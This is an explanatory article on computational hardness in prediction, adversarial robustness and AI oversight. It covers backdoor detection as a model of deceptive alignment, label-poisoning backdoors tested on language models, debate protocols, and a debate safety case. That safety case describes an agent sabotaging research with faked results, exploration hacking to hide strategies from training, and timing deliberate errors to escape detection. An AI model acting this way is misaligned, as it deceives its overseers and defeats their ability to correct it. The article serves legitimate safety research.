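A hospital that gives a patient a 30% chance of an illness can't check the figure against that patient, who either gets ill or doesn't. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues borrowed a standard for such predictions from cryptography. In the simplest version, set out in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), a test takes as input a person and an outcome, which is either what really happened or the result of flipping a coin weighted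 by the prediction. The predictor passes if no test in a chosen family can tell the two apart with an advantage above a set limit.

Suppose half of the patients smoke, and the true rates of illness are 60% for smokers and 10% for everyone else. A predictor that gives every patient a 35% chance of illness is right on average. But a test that flags smokers who got ill flags 30% of patients when the outcomes are real and 17.5% when they are simulated, an advantage of 0.125.

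Passing every test in this simplest version is known as multiaccuracy, and there is a short algorithm for achieving it. Let p(x) be the prediction for person x and p*(x) the true probability. For each test, let c(x) be its probability of answering yes if x gets ill, minus its probability of answering yes if x stays healthy. This number lies between −1 and 1. For the test above, it is 1 for smokers and 0 for others. The test's advantage is then the size of

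v = E[c(x)(p*(x) − p(x))]

If some test has an advantage above a, the algorithm replaces p(x) with p(x) + v·c(x). The average squared distance from the true probabilities changes as follows:

E[(p* − p − vc)²] = E[(p* − p)²] − 2v² + v²E[c²] ≤ E[(p* − p)²] − v²

The last step holds because c² is never more than 1. If a prediction leaves the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearer end brings it closer to the truth. Each correction therefore cuts the squared error by more than a². The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so there are fewer than 1/a² corrections. For a = 0.1, there are fewer than 100, however many people or tests there are. If every prediction starts at 1/2, the error starts at no more than 1/4, and there are fewer than 25.

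The algorithm can estimate v without access to p* by replacing p*(x) with the actual outcome, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, and averaging over many patients. With 10,000 patients, the standard error of the estimate for one test is at most 0.01. A large family of tests requires more data and a longer search for a test that still succeeds.

In the hospital example, the first correction raises the prediction for smokers from 35% to 47.5%. A test on nonsmokers then leads to a second correction, which lowers their prediction to 22.5%. Both tests now have an advantage of 0.0625, so the algorithm stops, although the predictions are still 12.5 percentage points off for both groups. Lowering a would make the predictions more accurate, but only for differences between patients that some test in the family checks. If the real cause of the illness were a gene that none of the tests covered, the predictions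 could be badly wrong for every patient and still pass.

Stricter versions give the test more information. Suppose the predictor gives half of the smokers 60% and the other half 40%, when the true rates are reversed. The average for smokers is right, so a test that uses only smoking status finds no error, but one that also uses the prediction can. Passing these tests amounts to multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right on average among the people in each group who received the same prediction. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced the idea as a protection against discrimination, proved that such a predictor need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. In the strictest versions, the test has access to the predictor itself. Dwork and colleagues show that a predictor can pass even these tests, but they also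 prove lower bounds on its complexity.

*Defensive Generation* (2026) covers outcomes richer than yes or no and predictions made one after another as results come in. Omniprediction is the goal of making one set of predictions that supports good decisions by people with different goals. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that a strong version of omniprediction is equivalent in power to multiaccuracy combined with ordinary calibration. Randomness makes predictors harder to audit, so *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) examines whether they need it to use their data as efficiently as possible. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) applies calibration and multiaccuracy to complexity theory, using them to prove a theorem about where the hard cases of a problem are concentrated.

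### The cost of passing every efficient test

All four theories replace "no test succeeds" with "no efficient test succeeds", or with a chosen family of tests, and a standard that was out of reach becomes attainable:

| Theory | What the unlimited standard would require | How the known construction meets the bounded one |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Knowing every logical consequence | Simulating more and more traders, then searching for prices |
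| Optimal estimators | The exact answer to every question | Trying all short programs on sample questions |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Knowing the value of every option, even when this is contradictory | Running an auction among hypotheses |
| Multiaccuracy | Each person's true probability | Adding up to 1/a² corrections, each based on one test |

Each construction runs many of the tests or competitors it has to withstand, so it usually takes longer than any one of them. For the theory of decisions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it could never collect the evidence needed to reject the hypothesis. But the extra time can be small. If the hypotheses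 take g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) times a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

A similar argument shows that a market with efficiently computable prices can't be a logical inductor. If an efficient trader could compute the day's prices in advance, it could find the price of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" and place a fixed order, buying if the price is below 50 cents and selling otherwise. A fixed order gets around the rule that trades must vary continuously with prices, and the trader would gain at least 50 cents a share.

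In cryptography, the adversary may use more computing time than the defender. A generator that runs in n² steps is supposed to withstand adversaries that take n³ or n¹⁰ steps, which is why its security rests on an unproved assumption. The reasoners in this section can run longer than their tests, so their existence can be proved without such an assumption. Better algorithms, such as those AI systems found in 2026, can't refute these theorems, but they could change what a reasoner ought to believe about a particular digit or secret bit.

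These guarantees protect a reasoner only from weaker adversaries. Someone with more computing power than the traders may still find a profitable bet, and an overseer weaker than the system it checks can't rule out errors that a stronger test would reveal. The theories also don't specify which goals an agent should have. Oesterheld and colleagues take the rewards as given, so an agent that met their standard perfectly would pursue a badly chosen reward as well as a well-chosen one.

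## Does computational hardness help the overseer or the system being overseen?

Computational hardness helps whichever side doesn't have to solve the hard problem. In encryption, the sender and receiver share a key, so only the eavesdropper faces the hard problem. Hardness makes the overseer of an AI system safer when an attacker must solve a hard problem to get something past the overseer, but it can keep the system's faults hidden when the overseer must solve one to find out what the system does.

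### A classifier that only unlimited attackers can fool

Image classifiers often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a mistake. Most work on provable defenses tries to show that no such inputs exist within some distance of the original, which would stop even an attacker with unlimited computing power. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020) sought a weaker guarantee, that efficient attackers cannot find adversarial examples even though they exist.

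They built one with digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to produce a short string for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the scheme is secure, no efficient attacker can produce a valid signature for a new message. The construction starts with any classifier that small changes can fool:

1. Whoever supplies an input x creates a fresh pair of keys and signs x.
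2. The supplier attaches the signature and the public key to x, writing the key in an error-correcting code, which has enough redundancy to recover the key even if some of its bits are wrong.
3. The new classifier recovers the key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the new classifier gives the old classifier's answer for x. Otherwise it reports tampering.

Suppose the old classifier misclassifies about 2% of ordinary inputs, and small changes to the inputs can raise its error rate to 90%. An attacker who alters x now needs a valid signature for the altered version. An efficient attacker can't forge one, and replacing the public key takes too many changes. If the coded key has 100,000 bits and can be recovered when up to 10% of them are wrong, the attacker would have to change more than 10,000 bits. The error rate under attack therefore stays at about 2%.

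An unlimited attacker can alter x as before, then try every possible string until one passes as a signature. Signatures are short, so the total change is still small, and the attacker succeeds 90% of the time.

A classifier can't always respond by reporting tampering. A self-driving car, for example, has to act when it sees a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues therefore constructed another, more artificial task in which the classifier must always answer yes or no. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, but attackers with unlimited computing power fool it half the time, so its answers against them are no better than chance.

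Neither construction makes an ordinary classifier more reliable. The original classifier is just as easy to fool, and a signature shows only that nobody altered the input after the supplier signed it. Traffic signs, for example, don't carry signatures. A camera could sign its pictures, but it would also sign a picture of a traffic sign with a misleading sticker on it. Garg and colleagues leave open whether hardness can protect practical tasks such as image classification.

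For some tasks, computational hardness can't protect a classifier. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, studied inputs made of n independent parts. They showed that if a classifier makes errors on such inputs at some constant rate, an efficient attacker can make it fail almost every time by changing about √n parts. With 10,000 parts, that is on the order of 100 changes. The theorem doesn't apply to the signed inputs because their parts are not independent. The signature depends on all of x, and an efficient attacker can't produce a valid signature for a changed x. The theorem doesn't settle the question for photographs either, because their pixels also depend on one another.

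Garg and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Suppose developers can efficiently train a classifier and generate inputs for it, and efficient attackers do noticeably worse against it than attackers with unlimited computation. Then someone can efficiently generate problems that almost always have solutions, but whose solutions no efficient procedure can find. This would rule out two of Impagliazzo's worlds, Algorithmica and Heuristica. A defense of this kind therefore needs more than P ≠ NP, and it carries the risk that a person or an AI system will refute the assumption behind it.

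### Finding a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a program misbehave on particular inputs, called triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when subtle cues indicate that it is in training and stops cooperating when they are missing. Their detection game has four steps:

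1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class of functions that answer yes or no.
2. The challenger draws a random trigger from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

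The order of the steps matters because an attacker who saw the trigger before choosing f could leave even a defender with unlimited computing power guessing. Suppose every function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. The attacker could pick an f that returns yes only on the trigger, and an f* that returns yes only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would almost always see a function that returns yes on one random input, along with an unrelated input on which the function returns no.

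With the steps in the right order, an unlimited defender's chances depend on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of its flexibility. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "yes if the temperature is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer for one temperature but can't give yes for the lower of two temperatures and no for the higher. Rules of the form "yes if the temperature is between s and t" have a VC dimension of 2, because they can produce all four patterns on two temperatures but can't give yes for the outer two of three and no for the middle one.

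Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible defender's probability of losing is the VC dimension times ε, within a constant factor and capped at 1/2. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the defender loses on the order of one game in a thousand. When ε is this small, the defender can usually predict f's output on the trigger from the outputs of the function it was given on other inputs. If that function's output on the trigger differs from the prediction, the function probably has a backdoor.

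The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so an efficient defender needs another one. If an efficient procedure can learn every function in the class from examples, an efficient defender can detect backdoors in that class, provided ε is small enough. But learning isn't always necessary. Christiano and colleagues proved that some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn in a model where all programs can consult a random oracle.

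Their negative result concerns the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. If one-way functions and program obfuscation both exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

The attacker in this proof changes the function's answer on only one of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Suppose n is 128 and every circuit in the class can be described in at most 128³ bits, or about 2 million. A class with VC dimension d must contain at least 2ᵈ functions, so the VC dimension here is also at most about 2 million. Multiplying that by 2⁻¹²⁸, the fraction of inputs changed, gives roughly 6 × 10⁻³³. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost never lose this game, while an efficient defender would do essentially no better than guessing. The attacker's procedure is also efficient, so the attacker needs the chance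 to write the program but no more computing power than the efficient defender.

An overseer may do better with programs that have a simple structure. A decision tree checks input bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaves, a uniformly random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of taking 30 or more steps. Suppose f and f* disagree on the trigger but on fewer than one input in 2⁶⁰ overall. If both trees answered the trigger within 30 steps, they would have checked at most 60 bits between them, and they would disagree on every input that shared those bits. That is at least one input in 2⁶⁰, which contradicts the assumption. One path must therefore be longer than 30 steps, and since the trigger is random for f, the long path almost certainly belongs to f*. The defender can detect the trigger by running the tree once and counting the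 steps.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic because it examines how the program reaches its answer. They have few other examples of mechanistic defenses, but think these may carry over to deceptive alignment better than defenses based on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system.

The analogy has other weaknesses. A deceptive system's triggers need not be random, which makes the overseer's task harder than the defender's. But ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscated program used in the proof, although neural networks can be hard to read for other reasons. The overseer may also have the training data and a record of the training. In the obfuscation proof, a defender who saw the original secret key could find the trigger easily, so more information could make up for limited computation.

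### When both sides face the same problem

An attacker who can't write the program directly may still be able to poison its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of training examples, for instance by marking which inputs should trigger the backdoor. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with as many labeled examples could learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

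Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules based on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the success rates of the attack and of the defender's attempt to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the key was fully random, so that learning the rule meant solving a problem cryptographers consider hard, both stayed at chance. But the argument depends on the defender having labeled examples of triggers, and an overseer may have none if triggers are rare. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the model's weights directly, as in the obfuscation theorem.

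According to *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters that screen requests to a chatbot cannot always separate harmful requests from benign ones.

Sometimes both sides have limited computation, but one has much more than the other. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, studied classification tasks, where every input has one correct label. They measure each side's resources by the size of the circuit it can use. For every task that circuits somewhat smaller than √S can learn, they proved that at least one of these exists:

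- An attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, using inputs that those defenders can't distinguish from ordinary ones.
- A defense of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S, either by answering mostly correctly or by flagging the attack.

For example, if S is a trillion, the weaker side must be well below a million. The task determines whether the attacker or the defender can use such an advantage.

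Some tasks, such as writing, have many valid answers, and the result doesn't extend to all tasks of this kind. Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues constructed one for which neither the attack nor the defense exists when the advantage is slightly smaller. Any fixed model that a defender publishes for this task will fail, but a defender who computes more after seeing the input can succeed. The task is artificial, but it gives an overseer a reason to save some computing power for examining suspicious cases as they arise.

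### Advice that everyone can read

An AI system may also be more powerful than both the attacker and the defender. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. When they told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, it refused. When they said they suspected a coworker of planning this against them, it listed tactics to watch for, which someone who wanted to hurt a coworker could also use. This raises the question of whether a more capable AI could find advice that helps only the person with good intentions.

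The theorem concerns a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. Both know the payoffs but may not be able to compute their best strategies. An AI without this limit gives advice, but it doesn't know who is asking, so both players can read what it says. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can compute everything the defender can and can solve systems of linear equations. Under these conditions, if the advice always lets the defender find her best strategy, it also always lets the attacker find his.

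The defender's best strategy is usually a set of options with a probability for each. In a large game, choosing which options to include is the difficult part. Once the AI publishes the defender's strategy, the attacker can see which attacks work best against it. He then only has to assign those attacks probabilities that make all the defender's chosen options equally good for her. In almost all games, these probabilities are the only solution to a system of linear equations.

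In a related example with a harder computation, a defender divides guards of different strengths between two sites, and an attacker chooses one site to attack with half the guards' total strength. A coin toss decides a tie at the left site, but the defender wins a tie at the right. If the guards can be divided into two equally strong groups, the attacker should go left two-thirds of the time. Otherwise, he should go left half the time. Guards with strengths 3, 5 and 8 can be divided equally, while guards with strengths 3, 5 and 6 cannot. For hundreds of guards, no known efficient procedure can tell in every case whether an equal division exists, and there is no such procedure unless P = NP. But if an equal division exists, the defender's best plan uses it two-thirds of the time, so an attacker who reads the plan only has to add up the strengths to confirm that the groups are equal.

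Mattsson and colleagues count this as harm because the attacker has learned his best strategy. A defender who follows the plan is still guaranteed the same average result whatever the attacker does, but the advice could hurt defenders who do something else. The theorem is also all-or-nothing, so it doesn't measure how much harm an AI could avoid by being slightly less helpful.

Public advice can be useless even when nobody faces a hard computation. Suppose a defender and her opponent each search one of two places for a treasure. A player who alone finds it scores 1 and the other scores 0, but if both search the same place, each scores 1/2. Without advice, both average 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she averages 3/4, but if it tells both players, her average is 1/2 again.

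Choosing what to reveal sometimes solves this. In another game with four equally likely situations, the outcome depends only on the defender's choice in two of them and only on the attacker's choice in the other two. Announcing the situation every time gives the defender an average of 1/2, but announcing it only when her choice matters raises her average to 3/4.

Another solution is for the AI to know whom it is helping. Companies already give only vetted users early access to some powerful models. An AI could also encrypt its advice with the defender's public key, so that only the attacker would face a hard problem, but the theorem's assumptions rule this out.

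### Agreement without an adversary

All the results so far involve an attacker. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) instead considers people and AI systems that cooperate honestly and have unlimited computing power. Each starts with private knowledge, and their beliefs may differ. For each of M objectives, such as privacy or harmlessness, they exchange messages until every pair of participants probably has nearly the same estimate of how well the objective is met.

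Even this can take a lot of communication. Nayebi proves a lower bound that grows in proportion to M. The full proof appears in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), and relies on cases like the following. Alice and Bob each have a random number between 0 and 1. They want their estimates of the average to be within 0.01 of each other at least 90% of the time. Their estimates are this close only when Bob's number falls within a window that covers 4% of its range. If Bob sends four bits, Alice can distinguish at most 16 cases, and 16 windows cover at most 64% of the range. Bob therefore has to send at least five bits, however much computing power they have.

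At five bits per objective, a thousand objectives would take only 5,000 bits. The total becomes prohibitive when the number of objectives is astronomically large, for example if people needed a separate objective for each combination of 100 yes-or-no circumstances. Like Marklund and colleagues' theorem about proxies, the proof also leaves out regularities in human values, which could reduce the number of bits needed. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to specify all of them, which seems sensible even if the number of bits actually grows more slowly.

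The published bound also grows with the square of the number of participants, but this part is less convincing because the proof adds up the communication needed for every pair. One message to the whole group could inform many pairs at once.

Participants with unlimited computation can always reach agreement eventually. In Nayebi's general method, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of possible situations, which would be about 10³⁰ with 100 yes-or-no features. For participants with limited computation, the known guarantee is far worse. In one example, where two agents have the same initial beliefs, a single objective and very loose accuracy requirements, the bound on the number of basic operations has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one method, which also requires the agents to imitate ideal reasoners closely, so a better method might need far fewer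 operations.

Nayebi proves that sampling-based methods can have trouble with rare cases. If two agents' beliefs differ only about something that happens one time in a billion, they may need on the order of a billion samples to notice. He therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where a mistake would be most dangerous, though an overseer still has to know which situations those are.

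The results differ mainly in whose computation is limited and who has to solve the hard problem:

| Result | Who has limited computation | Who benefits from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Signed inputs (Garg and colleagues) | The attacker | The defender |
| Inputs with independent parts (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody) | The attacker | Nobody, because an efficient attack exists |
| Obfuscated backdoors (Christiano and colleagues) | The defender; the attack is also efficient | The attacker |
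| Backdoors from poisoned labels (Kaneko) | Both sides | Neither, if the defender has labeled triggers |
| Screening of requests (*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*) | The filter | Whoever makes the harmful request |
| Classification with unequal resources (Gluch and colleagues) | Both sides, one much more than the other | The stronger side, but the task determines whether that can be the attacker or the defender |
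| Public advice (Mattsson and colleagues) | The attacker and the defender, but not the AI | Neither, once the AI publishes the defender's best strategy |
| Agreement on many objectives (Nayebi) | Nobody, in the lower bound | Nobody; the cost comes from communication |

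## How do conditional alignment arguments compare with cryptographic reductions?

A conditional alignment argument is an argument that an AI system is safe if certain stated but unproved premises hold. A proof by reduction is conditional in the same way. The value of either depends on how good the premises are and how tightly the conclusion is tied to them. Three examples from alignment research have premises explicit enough to compare: a theorem about debates between AI systems, a safety argument built on such debates, and a conjecture about circuits.

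### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed training two AI systems to debate an answer in front of a human judge, with a reward for the winner. The judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument. Suppose one system writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function, the second disputes one step of the trace, and after a few exchanges the judge only has to check which version of a library is installed. Irving and colleagues proved that such debates can settle very hard questions, but they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

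Debaters with limited computing power face the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice, one of the AI debaters, claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob, her opponent, can run a fast primality test, so he knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number. If he guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and Alice can then divide the range he picks into ten more. After six rounds, his chance of guessing right every time is one in a million.

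Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims that together determine the answer.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
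5. They break down that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

Alice wins points when Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses points when they do so in the other direction. In the last round, the human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

With the huge number, Bob can now give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. This agrees with his earlier certainty that the number isn't prime. Alice can't pick a range where his estimate is too high or too low unless she can factor the number herself. In the next round, he gives each smaller range a 1% chance, and she still gains nothing on average.

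### Stability

The new rules also let Bob cast doubt on correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 subclaims are all true, and they are. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, but together his claims imply that the conclusion is certainly false.

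Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims has a ρ of 100. Now suppose that 8 of 12 studies found that a drug works, and an argument concludes that a majority did. This argument has a ρ of 4, because Bob can overturn the conclusion only if at least 2 of the 8 are wrong, and to do that with certainty he has to give at least one of them a 25% or greater chance of being wrong.

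Stability limits how quickly Bob can hide a lie. Suppose ρ is 4 and he gives a true claim only a 60% chance. To stay consistent in the next round, his subclaim probabilities must make the claim fail 40% of the time, so at least one of them must be off by 10 percentage points or more. His error is now a quarter as large, but each round is worth four times as many points as the one before, so he still loses as many points. He can only delay this loss until the human judgment.

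The theorem has two parts, where d is the depth of the argument:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, honesty earns her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points on average, however much computing power Bob has.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small number η.

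Soundness doesn't require stability or any hardness assumption. If an argument is unstable, Alice may lose even when she is right, so the method fails to answer the question but doesn't reward a false answer.

The proof of soundness uses the idea behind Dwork and colleagues' predictors. Whenever Alice has a way to spot Bob's errors, the proof uses it to correct his probabilities, and it can make only a limited number of corrections. But each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, and developers have to hope that training finds him. Koblitz and Menezes criticized the reduction for NMAC because it, too, relied on something that exists but that nobody knows how to find.

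The numbers are discouraging even for a fairly stable argument. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5, ρᵈ⁺¹ is 4,096, so honesty may earn Alice only 0.00024 points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly once training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do noticeably better and Bob always responds to her strategy. But with these figures, the proof allows stability to fail on at most one question in about 410,000, and the same limit applies to failures in Alice's ability to answer the subclaims. The bound on Bob's size contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims and questions of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 4.5 × 10²⁵ steps, leaving out constants, although the fully expanded argument would have only 100,000 claims at the bottom. A trained Bob might need far fewer steps,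 but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The first version of the theorem was also wrong, because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the revised paper, dated July 2026.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely in a given setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, and then the developers reset the data center. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results. Their argument has four claims:

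1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment, because debate training continues.
4. Errors this rare can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues supports only part of the second claim. The claim also requires arguments about AI research to be stable, and Buhl and colleagues leave a blank where the evidence for this would go. It requires human judges who aren't systematically wrong, and a model that imitates them accurately, since people can't judge every debate. Buhl and colleagues also point out that a debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice.

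The first claim depends even more on the agent. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its reward would level off, and training would look finished. The safety case therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed and see whether her reward falls. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and they describe their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle as mostly a hunch.

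The fourth claim rests on arithmetic. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors were independent, a run would contain 10 on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in a million. But an agent that errs on purpose can choose when to err. Over 100 runs, the same error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to fill one entire run. Continued training is meant to stop such a streak early, which works only if the judges recognize the errors.

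Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a finished system, while engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism only partly applies to Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which would require developers to train and deploy the agent in a particular way.

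### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, we would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove the pattern. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this idea a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits without sending two inputs to the same output.

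Take a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit acts like a random shuffle of all strings, each of these inputs has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. We would therefore expect 2ⁿ such cases, and the chance of having none is about

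(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) to the power 2²ⁿ ≈ e to the power −2ⁿ

For n = 20, the probability is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. The center (ARC) suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n small gates, which gives fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits at this size, so we wouldn't expect even one of them to have the property by chance. Yet some circuits do have it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, so its obvious structure explains why it has the property.

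The conjecture is that every such circuit has a structure that someone could point out. More precisely, there is an efficient program, called a verifier, that reads a circuit along with a piece of advice of at most polynomial length, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice makes the verifier accept
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept

The advice doesn't have to prove anything, and the verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property. Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that none exists. ARC's researchers think NP = coNP is false. The 1% exception makes verification much easier, because the verifier can accept any circuit that looks unusual, such as one with odd proportions of different gates.

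The Alignment Research Center (ARC) cares about this because a trained neural network also predicts its training data surprisingly well, far better than a random network would. If the principle extends to networks, this performance has an explanation. The explanation might be as large as the network and unreadable to people, but a program could use it to estimate how often the network does something dangerous. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. A program could estimate this from about 3 million samples, while direct testing would take about 10¹⁸. The estimate depends on getting the structure right. If one hidden cue triggered all three conditions, the true chance would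 be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

The conjecture doesn't prove any of this. It covers only circuits with one particular property, and it states that advice exists without giving a way to find it. ARC has since moved to a related principle that is closer to its goal. According to this principle, every training procedure has a second procedure that takes about as long, tracks the training, and produces an explanation that helps an estimator do at least as well as sampling. The estimator must be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

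The original conjecture still appears to be open. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC researchers say that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. In ARC's experiments, small circuits with the property had very obvious structure, but that may not hold for large ones. A similar statement about triangles in graphs is true, for reasons the researchers consider relatively uninteresting. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a weak version implies much stronger ones, so refuting a strong version would also refute the weak one.

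*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), still relies on the general principle. It acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into useful advice, and says that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC has also started a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. The contest tests ARC's methods, but random networks don't have the structure that training creates.

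### Six points of comparison

The table compares these arguments with the reduction from a stream cipher to its generator:

| | Stream cipher | Debate theorem | Debate safety case | No-coincidence conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How precise is the premise? | Exact | Exact for a given argument, but nobody knows which real questions satisfy it | Partly informal, as with "good human input" | Exact for circuits, informal for neural networks |
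| Can one public counterexample refute it? | Yes, a long list of strings sorted correctly | No, because some exceptions are allowed | Yes for a given model, if someone shows that it is holding back | No |
| Does the proof turn a failure into a solved problem? | Yes, an attack on the generator | Partly, since Alice's successes could improve Bob, but nobody can run the procedure | No | No |
| How much is lost in the numbers? | A factor of about 2 | The reward for honesty can shrink to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, and Bob may need to be enormous | Unknown, because the error rates are blank | Unknown, because the polynomials are unspecified |
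| Who has tried to break it? | Cryptanalysts for decades, and now AI systems | Its authors, including three who joined after finding an error | Its authors and a few critics | ARC, some computer scientists and forum commenters |
| Does failure show before harm? | If whoever finds an attack publishes it | Often, as a low reward for Alice | Only if the judges recognize the errors | Only if tests happen to reveal the rare behavior |

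A counterexample to a conjecture can be very short. In 2026, a function that fit into a single social media post refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is a famous claim about which functions can be reversed. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains that other mathematicians could easily check the counterexample because it was so short.

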